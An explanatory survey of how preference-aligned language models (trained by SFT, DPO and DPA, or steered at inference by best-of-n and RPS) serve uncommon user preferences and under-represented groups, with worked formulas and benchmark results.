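# How well preference-aligned language models serve under-represented preferences, and how to improve them without retraining

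## What is an under-represented preference?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Its developers first train it on a very large body of text, which gives it fluency and general knowledge. They then tune it on a much smaller set of examples of the answers people want, a stage called preference alignment. These examples cover some preferences well, such as wanting a helpful answer to a plain question, and others hardly at all. An under-represented preference is one that the examples hardly cover, so the model may have had little or no training in meeting it, even if a user states it clearly.

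One remedy is to collect more data and train again, which takes computing time and requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An inference-time method leaves the weights unchanged and changes only how the model produces answers, or how a program picks among them. Robust Preference Selection (RPS), one such method, generates answers for preferences near the user's own and keeps the one that suits the user best. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that RPS wins up to 69% of comparisons on rarely covered preferences. How much this result means depends on how the models learned their preferences and what the winning answers were compared with.

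### Training on preferences

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a developer collects prompts with good answers and adjusts the model's weights to make those answers more probable. If $x$ is a prompt, $y$ its answer and $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to $y$, SFT minimises the average of $-\log \pi_\theta(y|x)$ over the collection. The answers may be demonstrations that people wrote or the winners of earlier comparisons. Either way, the training data contains only answers to imitate, and the loss has no term for answers the model should avoid.

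Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) adds the losers. Each item in its data is a prompt with two answers and a label for the better one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a standard account of such labels, the Bradley–Terry model. Every answer has a hidden reward $r$, and a labeller picks $y_1$ over $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Earlier practice, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first fitted a separate reward model to the labels and then trained the language model to score well on it. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the language model can stand in for the reward model. An answer's reward equals $\beta \log (\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone, and that term cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same prompt.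 What remains is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(h(y_w) - h(y_l))\big)\big], \qquad h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x).$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, $h(y)$ is the change in an answer's log-probability since DPO began, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before DPO (usually the SFT model), and $\beta$ is a constant that sets how strongly training keeps the model close to that copy. At the start the model is identical to its copy, so the quantity inside $\sigma$ is zero and the loss on each pair is $\log 2$, about 0.693. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, with $\beta = 0.1$ the quantity inside $\sigma$ becomes $0.1 \times (\log 2 + \log 2) \approx 0.139$ and the loss falls to about 0.626. Each update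 raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with a stronger effect on pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

A DPO label records which answer won, but not why. If two users out of three favour one answer and the third favours another, a single reward ends up scoring the majority's choice higher. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, kept several rewards separate because of this averaging. Their method, Directional Preference Alignment (DPA), trains one model to follow numerical weights in its prompt, for instance a large weight on helpfulness and a negative one on verbosity.

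DPA needs a reward model that rates each attribute separately. Wang and colleagues built one from Mistral-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights, using two public datasets. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated four answers to each of 64,000 prompts. UltraFeedback has no verbosity ratings, so they also used HelpSteer, in which human labellers rated 37,000 answers on five attributes, including verbosity.

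The language model then learns by rejection sampling. For each prompt, the training program draws five sets of weights and has the model write 16 answers under each set. The reward model rates the answers, and the program combines the ratings according to the weights and keeps the best of the 16. Each prompt therefore yields five training examples, each consisting of the prompt, one set of weights and the answer that best satisfied them. The model trains on these examples exactly as in SFT, with the weights written into the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes the user's message. Wang and colleagues ran four rounds. Each round started from the same SFT model, drew its answers from the previous round's model, and used the half of the prompts that the previous round had not used. The first round drew its answers from a model trained with SteerLM, an earlier method whose models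 accept desired ratings as input. Wang and colleagues also mixed in original UltraFeedback answers, about 15% of the data, so that the model would not lose what it had already learned.

The finished model accepts any weights a user cares to type. It has practised only on the ones the program drew.

### Preferences as directions

The weights and ratings have a simple geometry. A reward vector is the list of a reward model's separate scores for one answer; with two attributes it is $\mathbf{r} = (r_h, r_v)$, for helpfulness and verbosity. A preference vector is a list of weights of total length one, $\mathbf{v} = (v_h, v_v)$ with $v_h^2 + v_v^2 = 1$. Such a vector is a point on a circle, so a single angle $\theta$ describes it: $\mathbf{v} = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. At 0° only helpfulness counts. Positive angles ask for more verbosity and negative angles for less. The preference vector of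 the user being served is the target preference, and an answer's target score is the weighted sum

$$\mathbf{v}^\top \mathbf{r} = v_h r_h + v_v r_v.$$

Haoxiang Wang's published documentation for the DPA reward model includes a real example in which the prompt asks for synonyms of "beautiful" and the answer is a bare list of nine words. On a scale from 0 to 100, the model rates the answer 68.99 for helpfulness and 35.85 for verbosity. A user who wants helpful but short answers might set $\mathbf{v} = (0.8, -0.6)$, an angle of about -37°. The target score for this user is $0.8 \times 68.99 - 0.6 \times 35.85 = 55.19 - 21.51 = 33.68$. For a user at 45°, who weights helpfulness and verbosity equally, the same list scores $0.707 \times (68.99 + 35.85) = 74.1$.

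A longer answer with ratings of 70 and 60 would score 20.0 for the first user and 91.9 for the second. The bare list scores 33.68 and 74.1, so the first user wants the list and the second wants the longer answer, although both care about helpfulness. Target scores can rank answers only under the same preference vector, because changing the weights changes the scale. The list's higher score for the second user therefore doesn't show that it serves that user better than the first.

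The helpfulness and verbosity scores also depend on which of the reward model's ten outputs are used. The 68.99 is a HelpSteer-style helpfulness rating. When training DPA, Wang and colleagues instead defined helpfulness as the average of four UltraFeedback ratings, which is 57.6 for this answer. Mao and colleagues say they use the first output as helpfulness and the sixth as verbosity, but in Wang's order verbosity is fifth and the sixth output is UltraFeedback's overall score, which is 63.8 here. The error may be only in Mao and colleagues' description, since the reward model's input text lists six attributes with verbosity last. If their code also uses the sixth output as verbosity, their target scores reward general quality where they mean to reward length.

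### The coverage gap

Mao and colleagues define the coverage gap with sets of directions. Let $\mathcal{V}_{\text{user}}$ be all possible preference vectors and $\mathcal{V}_{\text{train}}$ those that training used. Let $\mathcal{N}_\epsilon(\mathcal{V}_{\text{train}})$ be every vector within a distance $\epsilon$ of some training vector. Then

$$\text{Gap} = \mathcal{V}_{\text{user}} \setminus \mathcal{N}_\epsilon(\mathcal{V}_{\text{train}}),$$

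that is, all the preferences that lie far from every preference used in training. The definition leaves $\epsilon$ open, and it is all or nothing: a direction that training visited once counts as covered just as much as one it visited ten thousand times.

We can apply the definition to DPA because its training set of directions is known exactly. Wang and colleagues drew angles uniformly from -45°, which trades helpfulness equally against brevity, to 0°, which is pure helpfulness. (Their evaluation section gives a positive verbosity weight at the -45° end, probably because a minus sign was left out.) If $\epsilon$ is 5°, for example, the covered arc runs from -50° to 5°. Much of the remaining circle is unimportant, since half of all directions give helpfulness zero or negative weight. But the gap also includes everyone who wants more than a little extra length and everyone who cares a good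 deal more about brevity than helpfulness.

Wang and colleagues left out positive angles on purpose, because they thought it unnecessary to reward verbosity as well as helpfulness. Ratings of the two rise together, so a model that learns to be more helpful also grows wordier. They cite a case in which answers reached 2.5 times their former length over repeated rounds of DPO. Their argument is reasonable, and it suggests that someone at 30° may get most of the length they want from a model trained only for pure helpfulness. If a preference falls in the gap, the model was not trained on it, but we still have to measure whether the model serves that user badly.

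The released model also lets users choose directions outside the training range. Wang's published instructions suggest a helpfulness weight of at least 71 out of 100, which corresponds to at most 45° from pure helpfulness, but they do not say on which side. Their only worked example uses -15°. A user who enters 71 for both attributes follows the instructions but lands 45° from the nearest direction in training, which is as far as the training range is wide. Mao and colleagues test RPS on this untrained side, at eight angles from 10° to 45°. The 10° angle would not lie in the gap if $\epsilon$ were 10° or more.

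The definition fits SFT and DPO models less well because their training examples carry no preference vectors. $\mathcal{V}_{\text{train}}$ is therefore empty, and the gap, taken literally, is the entire circle. Mao and colleagues write the same numerical weights into the prompts of an SFT model and a DPO model, and still treat larger angles as further from training. For these models, an angle of 45° describes an unusual request but does not measure distance from anything in their training.

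### Missing weights, missing answers, missing people

The coverage gap concerns missing weights, meaning combinations of attributes that were never requested during training. Other researchers use "coverage" and "under-representation" for answers missing from the training pairs, or for people whom nobody consulted. Evidence about one of these gaps is of little use for judging the others.

Counts of what a dataset's comparisons are about give some evidence about missing weights, though less directly than results broken down by preference angle. *MAPES* (2026) sorted 37,663 UltraFeedback pairs by the attribute on which the chosen answer led the rejected one by most. Helpfulness accounted for 14,169 pairs, honesty for 11,393, instruction-following for 6,352 and truthfulness for 5,749. The sorting somewhat exaggerates the imbalance, because it broke ties in a fixed order that put helpfulness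 first, and a pair sorted under helpfulness can still teach a model something about truthfulness. Even so, truthfulness is thinly covered here, though less severely under-represented than DPA's positive angles, which have no examples.

Most theoretical work on DPO concerns answers missing from the training data. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) state a theorem that if a high-reward answer never appears in the distribution from which the pairs come, a DPO update leaves its probability unchanged. This is an idealisation, because a neural network uses the same weights for all answers, so changing the probability of one usually changes others. The main point still holds, because the loss has no term that favours an answer outside the data. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that methods that learn from a fixed set of comparisons, including DPO, need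 coverage of the whole range of answers to reach the best model, while methods that generate new answers during training can work with partial coverage. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) also defines coverage as a relation between two models' distributions over answers. These results don't involve attribute weights or users, and a good answer can be missing from the pairs even when it satisfies the most common preference.

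A preference can be under-represented because the people who hold it are missing from the data. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* that preferences differ by region, demographic group and language and shift with culture, while alignment relies on fixed datasets. Evidence on this shortage has to come from people, or at least from data on how their values differ. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces such a dataset, Community Alignment, and finds that the usual ways of collecting comparisons fail to teach models diverse preferences, even where values clearly differ around the world. It attributes this failure to models producing answers that are too similar. Missing people and missing answers can therefore have a common cause, because an annotator who sees only similar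 answers cannot record a preference for a different one. A new way of sampling the answers made under-served preferences considerably easier to learn.

The work on DPA and RPS is partly motivated by under-represented people, but its tests cover under-represented preference weights. Wang and colleagues write of unfairness to under-represented groups, yet GPT-4 rated the data they used to tune their model, so there was no annotator pool from which a group could be absent. Mao and colleagues write of individual needs, and they chose their eight test directions without surveying users. A good result at 45° applies to one pair of weights, which may help a reader who likes long answers. It leaves open how well the model serves someone whose language the annotators did not speak.

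### Best-of-n and win rate

Best-of-n, the simplest inference-time method, draws $n$ answers to one prompt, scores each, and returns the one with the highest score. DPA uses it during training, with $n = 16$. Mao and colleagues compare RPS with a best-of-n baseline that draws five answers for the target preference and keeps the one with the best target score. RPS instead draws one answer for each of five neighbouring preferences and selects in the same way. The two methods differ only in where the candidates come from, so any benefit from having five tries or from a scorer that uses the user's weights applies to both.

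That benefit can be large. If answers are independent draws, no two tie, and the judge agrees perfectly with the scorer, the best of $n$ beats one further draw with probability $n/(n+1)$, which is 83% for $n = 5$. Real judges do not always agree with the scorer. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) warns that a larger $n$ can also amplify the scorer's errors, because choosing the highest score favors answers that the scorer overrates.

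A win rate is the share of paired comparisons in which a judge prefers one method's answer to another's. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, write it as an average over prompts $x$, answers $y$ from the model under test and answers $y_0$ from a comparison model:

$$\text{Win rate} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0}\left[P(\text{judge prefers } y \text{ to } y_0)\right].$$

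A model compared with itself has a 50% win rate, so 50% means no difference. Zhang and Ranganath also work out how far SFT on preferred answers can raise the win rate above 50% when the pairs come from the model itself. The win rate over the original model is 0.5 plus twice the variance in the original model's answers' win rates against one another. A model whose answers are all equally liked gains nothing. If a judge ranks all answers strictly and consistently, the formula gives two thirds, the same as best-of-2 against a single draw.

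The win rate that marks parity depends on how ties are counted. The judge in the RPS tests can answer A, B or Tie. If a method wins 40 comparisons, loses 35 and ties 25, its win rate is 53% when ties are dropped, 52.5% when they are split evenly, and 40% when wins are divided by all comparisons. A 50% win rate means parity only under the first two rules.

A win rate depends as much on the comparison model as on the model under test. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) compares against the original model and notes that any other would do in principle. A 60% win rate against a single draw is a different result from 60% against best-of-5, and neither shows how good the winning answers are. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of winning depends only on the difference between two rewards. A win rate of 69% on one prompt corresponds to a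 difference of 0.80, which could come from rewards of 5.8 and 5.0 or from rewards of -4.2 and -5.0, so the user may like both answers or neither. For the same reason, a win rate that rises with the preference angle may mean that the method improves on unusual requests, that the comparison model gets worse, or that both get worse but the comparison model does so faster.

Measuring how well either method serves a user requires a fixed standard. AlpacaEval-2.0, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues used, compares every model's answers to 805 prompts with the same reference answers from GPT-4-turbo, so a falling score means that the judge rated the answers worse. The judge is also GPT-4-turbo, and its ratings reflect its own preferences regardless of the weights the user has set.

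## How well do aligned models serve uncommon preferences?

Direct tests show that aligned models meet some uncommon preferences less well than common ones, but these failures don't always match gaps in the training data. The clearest losses occur when a request asks for only one of two attributes that usually occur together, such as difficult wording and a formal tone. Evidence about under-represented people is more mixed. Benchmarks from 2026 suggest that models also fail individual users because they lack information about what those users want.

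### DPA against SteerLM, DPO and SFT in 2024

Wang and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of the training methods when they evaluated their own method, DPA. The evaluation is now dated, since it comes from 2024 and uses a model with seven billion parameters. They took 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts and ten preference vectors. For each combination of prompt and vector, the DPA model generated two answers, which the reward model rated for helpfulness and verbosity. The average ratings at the ten vectors trace a curve, the reward front, which shows how much helpfulness falls as the user asks for shorter answers. SteerLM also produced a curve, from five verbosity settings. The DPO and SFT models don't accept preference weights, so each produced a single point.

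From the first round of training, DPA's front lay beyond the results of all three rivals, meaning that for each rival result, some DPA setting did at least as well on both helpfulness and brevity and better on one of them. Each further round pushed the front outward. The comparison was fair in one respect, since all the models came from the same SFT checkpoint and learned from UltraFeedback. SteerLM may have done worse because its users request particular ratings, such as helpfulness 10 and verbosity 1, and for some prompts no answer has both. DPA users instead set weights, which request only the best trade-off available.

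However, the grading favoured DPA, because the reward model used for grading had also picked DPA's training examples, while the DPO model had never trained against it. The ten test vectors also lay within DPA's training range, so the front shows that DPA serves preferences within that range well, but not how it serves preferences outside it.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, DPA still beat SteerLM but was only competitive with DPO. Wang and colleagues suggest that DPA had closely fitted their reward model, whose preferences differ from those of the judge, GPT-4-turbo. The judging also doesn't account for the user's weights, so a model can lose a comparison because its response is as brief as the user requested.

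### Requests that go against the usual pattern

A better test of unusual requests measures whether the text changed as the user asked. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a test for rewriting. The researchers point out that people often ask for text that is longer and more formal but rarely for text that is shorter and more formal, so a benchmark drawn from real chats hardly tests the rarer request. Their study therefore concerns missing weights, as the coverage gap does, although they did not count requests in any model's training data.

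Four numbers between 0 and 1 describe each text's reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Fixed formulas compute all four, so the errors cannot come from a faulty judge. The source texts come from news articles, Reddit posts, novels and screen synopses, weighted so that all regions of this four-dimensional goal space count about equally. Each request changes three of the four attributes by random amounts and leaves the fourth alone. A template turns the amounts into words, such as "slightly more formal" or "much longer". The main test has 64 source texts with 32 requests each, for a total of 2,048 requests.

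Let $\mathbf{z}_0$ be the position of the source text, $\mathbf{z}^*$ the position the user asked for and $\hat{\mathbf{z}}$ the position of the rewrite. The steering error is the distance $\lVert \mathbf{z}^* - \hat{\mathbf{z}} \rVert$. Chang and colleagues split it into a part along the requested direction and a part at right angles to it:

$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{\lVert(\mathbf{z}^* - \hat{\mathbf{z}})_{\parallel}\rVert}{\lVert \mathbf{z}^* - \mathbf{z}_0 \rVert}, \qquad \text{side effects} = \frac{\lVert(\mathbf{z}^* - \hat{\mathbf{z}})_{\perp}\rVert}{\lVert \hat{\mathbf{z}} - \mathbf{z}_0 \rVert}$$

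Suppose a text has reading difficulty 0.4 and formality 0.4, and the user wants difficulty 0.7 with formality unchanged. The model returns a text at 0.6 on both. The steering error is $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.22$. Miscalibration is $0.1/0.3 \approx 0.33$, because the model made two thirds of the requested change in difficulty. The side-effect score is $0.2/0.28 \approx 0.71$, because formality changed as much as difficulty did. This score is the sine of the angle between the requested change and the actual one, which is 45° here.

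That is close to the best result in the study. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, had a median side-effect score of 0.718 and a median steering error of 0.452, compared with an error of 0.770 for choosing levels at random. Larger models judged the size of a change better, but their side effects hardly improved. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 to 0.455 for the 70-billion-weight version. The term "side effects" is slightly misleading, because some of what is measured is requested changes made in the wrong proportions. If a user asks for equal changes in difficulty and formality and the model changes only difficulty, the score is again 0.71, although the model changed nothing that the user wanted to keep.

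In a separate comparison, Llama 3.3 70B made larger errors when it had to move difficulty and formality in opposite directions, for instance to make a text harder to read but less formal. Its median error was 0.535 on these requests, about a third higher than the 0.404 when both had to move in the same direction. GPT-4.1 and the largest DeepSeek and Qwen3 models in the study showed the same pattern. This is partly because the models tend to change the two together. When asked only to make a text harder to read, Llama 3.3 70B tended to make it more formal too, which works against a user who wants harder but less formal text.

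Chang and colleagues repeated the test without the weighting, so that common kinds of text dominated. If errors were concentrated in the rare regions, they should have dropped noticeably, but they stayed about the same, rising slightly. This is evidence against the idea that models fail wherever examples are scarce, but it does not refute it, because "common" here means common among the 8,303 texts they had collected, which may differ from what was common in alignment data. Together with the result on opposed requests, it suggests that an unusual combination of changes causes more trouble than an unusual starting text.

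Better prompts helped only partly. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best wording reduced median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444, but side effects remained severe. Best-of-n sampling, which kept the draw with the lowest measured error, worked better. With four draws, the 8B model reached a median error of 0.404, compared with 0.429 for a single attempt by GPT-4.1. Each further doubling of the draws lowered the error by at most 0.031. The model can therefore produce much better rewrites than it usually does, but finding them here required a scorer that measured the user's goal exactly.

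In a simpler test with two attributes, difficulty and formality, retraining the 8B model with reinforcement learning that rewarded low steering error cut its mean error from 0.300 to 0.119, while the best of 128 draws from the original model reached 0.210. The gap in side effects between opposed and same-direction requests also shrank, from 0.114 to 0.005, but mainly because side effects on same-direction requests rose from 0.216 to 0.322. Those on opposed requests barely changed, from 0.330 to 0.317. Chang and colleagues take the smaller gap as a sign of more independent control, but these figures support a less favourable reading. The original model's scores may be flattering, however, because in the main two-attribute test it returned 13% of texts unchanged, and an unchanged text has no side effects.

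### People with uncommon views

Someone from an under-represented group may want an ordinary combination of attributes and still disagree with the model about what a good answer contains, so work on these groups has to ask a different question. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, tested what happens to such differences when developers fine-tune a model to reflect many cultures. They used 31 questions from the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire on social and political values, and 80 respondents from each of 14 countries. They prompted the model to answer as a person of a given country, region, sex, age, class, education and marital status, then compared its choice with the real respondent's, giving partial credit for near misses on graded scales.

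Six open models with four to nine billion parameters were given the test before and after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the answers of 20 other respondents per country. Fine-tuning increased every model's agreement with the respondents but reduced the differences between its answers for different countries. Human answers differ between countries by 37.9 on the scale used, while the models' answers differed by 17.5 to 31.2 before fine-tuning and by less than 11 afterwards.

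Two simpler counts show how this happened. After fine-tuning, the majority choice rate, which is the share of a model's answers that match the most common human answer, rose from 39–42% to 48–58%, compared with 50% for people. The choice pool, which is the number of different options among the answers to a question, fell from 2.1–2.7 to 1.1–1.7, compared with 3.6 for people. Several of the fine-tuned models gave almost every persona the same answer. The models always gave their single most probable answer, which hides less likely ones, but they did so before fine-tuning too, so this cannot explain the drop in the choice pool.

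The answer that models gave for every persona sometimes differed from the majority's answer. More than half of the human respondents said that they trust people of another nationality somewhat, but nearly all the fine-tuned models answered "do not trust very much" for every persona.

Zhang and colleagues warn that minorities pay for the higher average. Their main example is a Nigerian persona, for which the agreement score of Qwen2.5 7B fell from 51.52 to 37.59. The full results for this comparison, which covers the Nigerian cohort with the lowest agreement, are less uniform:

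| Model | Before fine-tuning | After SFT | After SFT without US and Australian data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 51.61 | 52.42 | 44.80 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.52 | 37.59 | 39.18 |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.40 | 51.88 | 42.83 |
| Mistral 7B | 44.44 | 48.21 | 43.19 |
| Llama 3 8B | 47.85 | 47.67 | 42.92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.36 | 42.47 | 38.17 |

Three of the six models served the cohort better after ordinary SFT, and the average fell by only about two points. The Qwen2.5 result is the worst case. All six models got worse only in the version that left out American and Australian respondents, where the average fell by seven points. A shortage of Nigerian data does not explain this, because Nigeria supplied 1,788 of the 24,324 training examples, slightly more than an even share, and its share grew when the other two countries were left out. However, the 20 Nigerians whose answers the models learned may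 not have included anyone from this cohort.

The study measures only how well a model imitates respondents, and a model that imitates a Nigerian respondent badly might still answer that person's questions well. Zhang and colleagues also tested only SFT, so the results may not hold for DPO.

A model may also lose the ability to recognise which answer such a person would prefer. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) looked for this loss in activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads a text. They ran pairs of chosen and rejected answers through versions of Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 from before and after alignment, and measured the distance between the average activation for chosen answers and the average for rejected ones. On three standard preference datasets, alignment increased this distance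 by up to 40%.

The opposite happened on PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people of diverse backgrounds. When Galatolo and Beloucif grouped the conversations by location and age, the pretrained models separated chosen answers from rejected ones, but the aligned versions separated them much less or not at all. They conclude that alignment erases preferences unlike those in its training data, and that aligned models are poor judges for people who hold such preferences.

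"Erases" overstates the evidence. The PRISM result comes from one small model, Llama 3.2 1B, and is reported without figures for the separation. The distance between averages also doesn't reliably show what a model can still distinguish. On the standard datasets, the accuracy of a simple classifier reading the activations changed by no more than three percentage points after alignment, even though the averages had moved. Most of the information might likewise remain on PRISM despite the smaller distance. The warning about judges still matters because many tests of alignment rely on them. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends checking automated judges against people, particularly on perspectives unfamiliar to the judge.

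Galatolo and Beloucif also tried to serve one of these groups, people aged 18 to 24 in Africa. They trained the classifier on 500 of the group's labelled pairs, used it to label the rest of PRISM, and tuned two models on those labels. They then compared each with a model tuned directly on all the group's own labels. In six of eight comparisons, the model tuned on the classifier's labels gave answers more similar to those the group had preferred. Similarity to a preferred answer only roughly indicates whether a person would like the new one.

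Current commercial models also favour some cultures over others. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) found a bias towards individualist values in Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini. The bias was about equally strong in Claude and GPT-5.4, and smaller but still clear in Gemini.

### Personal preferences and current models

A group's average can hide its members' preferences, just as a population's average can hide the group's preferences. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked 20 models separately for each of 115 visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Each visitor had voted at least 25 times. The personal rankings had an average correlation with the overall ranking of 0.43 under the Elo rating system used in chess, and 0.04, or almost none, under the Bradley–Terry model.

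Gârbacea and colleagues read this as strong evidence that a common ranking fails most users, but much of the disagreement could be noise. An average visitor in the sample wrote 59 prompts, so each model appeared in only about six of that person's comparisons. Rankings built on so few votes would differ considerably even if everyone had the same taste. The large difference between the results of two ways of scoring the same votes also suggests noise.

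*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao et al., 2026) avoids this difficulty by using each user's own criteria. Each of its 2,830 questions has one answer that follows the asker's criteria and one that deliberately neglects them. A model has to pick the answer that follows them, so guessing would be right half the time. Gemini 3 Flash scored between 72% and 76% across three subject areas, Claude Sonnet 4.6 between 67% and 74%, and GPT-5.1 between 65% and 71%. These scores may be inflated, because human raters found the neglectful answers somewhat less helpful in general (4.3 to 4.6 out of 5, against 4.9 to 5.0 for the others) and because Gemini 3 Flash wrote the answers that it later judged.

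The models in this test saw the question and the answers but no information about the user, so their accuracy depended mostly on how much the user's criteria overlapped with what people generally like. That overlap is smallest for users with uncommon preferences. Adding the user's past questions to the prompt lowered accuracy. When a separately trained model first turned those questions into a list of likely criteria, accuracy recovered and often exceeded the original level. When the models were given the true criteria, accuracy was nearly perfect. These models therefore had more trouble identifying a user's criteria than applying them, which is encouraging for methods in which the user states the preference outright.

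Picking the better of two prepared answers is also easier than choosing among answers a model has generated. Ma and colleagues had six reward models each choose the best of 16 answers, then ranked the models by the quality of their choices. This ranking correlated only 0.26 with the models' ranking on the benchmark, though the correlation was even lower for two earlier benchmarks.

Models still have much room for improvement even when tests give them more information about the user. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) tests models on recommendations and other tasks that depend on a person's history across several platforms. Claude Opus 4.8, running in the coding agent Claude Code, scored highest at 53.7%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 53.4%. These scores combine many kinds of task and do not measure performance on uncommon preferences separately.

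In *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in conversation, models had to predict which replies people preferred. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, ordering 64.6% of pairs correctly. Five of the eleven models produced rankings that were, on average, slightly negatively correlated with people's own. These five included GPT-5.4, Grok 4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so size and recency did not guarantee success.

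A model can appear to personalise by relying on stereotypes, such as assuming that older users want formal answers. *APM* (2026) blocks this shortcut by linking users' traits to style preferences arbitrarily, so a model has to learn the preferences from the conversation history. Another shortcut is to make the same change for everyone. *UXBench Pro* (2026) found that most assistants shortened their answers when they received a user's profile, and that the ones that shortened them most tended to lose the most approval. Only GPT-5.5 did not systematically shorten its answers. Profiles helped most when the right answer depended on the user and the conversation had not yet revealed what that user wanted.

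## Why does preference training leave gaps?

Some of the failures described so far happen because a model lacks information about what the user wants. Others come from training and would remain even if every user stated their preferences exactly. The DPO loss depends only on answers in the comparison data, and comparing some answers more often than others can distort what a model learns from them. A single reward averages the preferences of users who disagree. A model that takes preference weights as input avoids this averaging, but it may have been trained too little on the weights that are hardest to satisfy.

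### Answers that nobody compared

DPO can reach its lowest possible loss while most of the probability sits on an answer that never appeared in the data. Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, show this with a model that has only three possible answers to a prompt. Before training, their probabilities are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The data contains one comparison, in which the first answer beat the second. The DPO loss is then

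$$\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{0.3}{0.2}\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(y_2|x)}{\pi_\theta(y_1|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right),$$

which is zero whenever the second answer has probability zero and the first does not. Probabilities of 0.2, 0 and 0.8 therefore give zero loss, although the preferred answer has become less likely than before and the answer that nobody compared has gained 0.3. Probabilities of 1, 0 and 0 also give zero loss. SFT on the preferred answer has a loss of $-\log \pi_\theta(y_1|x)$, which is zero only in this last case.

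Neither SFT nor DPO ensures that a user who wants the third answer can get it. SFT, carried to its limit, removes that answer, and the DPO loss is equally low whether the answer disappears or dominates.

No real model reaches zero loss, because a language model gives every answer some probability. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio of the second answer's probability to the first's must shrink by a factor of about $10^{20}$ to reach even a loss of 0.01. The example shows which outcomes the loss permits, but real training stops long before reaching any of them.

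The same freedom exists with any number of answers. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove that one can take any model that minimises the DPO loss, multiply the probabilities of all the compared answers by a common factor, and spread the remaining probability over the other answers in any way. The resulting model still minimises the loss, because the loss depends only on ratios between the compared answers' probabilities. In contrast, the reinforcement-learning objective from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO has a single optimum, where the probability of every answer, including those outside the data, is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$.

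The rise from 0.5 to 0.8 seems to contradict the theorem by Pan and colleagues, under which a DPO update leaves the probability of an uncovered answer unchanged. They conflict because the proof changes each answer's log-probability separately, without requiring the probabilities to sum to one. If the model instead stores one adjustable score per answer, it can convert the scores to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. A DPO step then raises the preferred answer's score, lowers the rejected answer's score by the same amount, and leaves the uncovered answer's score unchanged. If the preferred, rejected and uncovered answers start with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, moving the two scores by 0.5 changes the probabilities to 0.443, 0.109 and 0.448, so the uncovered answer becomes less likely. If they start at 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, the same step gives 0.182, 0.267 and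 0.551, so the uncovered answer becomes more likely.

If two answers are both missing from the preference data, DPO never changes the ratio between their probabilities, so it cannot favour an excellent answer over a useless one.

In this simple model, further steps lead to probabilities of 1, 0 and 0. The probabilities can end at 0.2, 0 and 0.8 only if something lowers the preferred answer's probability, which the shared weights in a real network can do. When Kim and colleagues took one training step on a single pair, the preferred answer became more likely and the rejected one less likely. An answer similar in meaning to the preferred one also became noticeably more likely, while unrelated answers hardly changed. When they took a step on many pairs at once, many of the preferred answers became less likely.

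Yin and colleagues saw the same loss over longer training. They ran SFT and DPO on three code-writing models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights and tracked 500 prompts with several answers each. SFT made the preferred answers more likely, but DPO made every kind of answer they tracked less likely on average, including the preferred ones, even when it followed SFT. They attribute this to a "squeezing effect", in which the lost probability moves to whichever answer was already most likely.

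This could harm users with uncommon preferences, since the answer a model is most likely to give is unlikely to be the one they want. But training may also make an uncovered answer more likely if it resembles a covered winner. Neither experiment tracked answers to unusual requests, so it is unknown which effect is larger.

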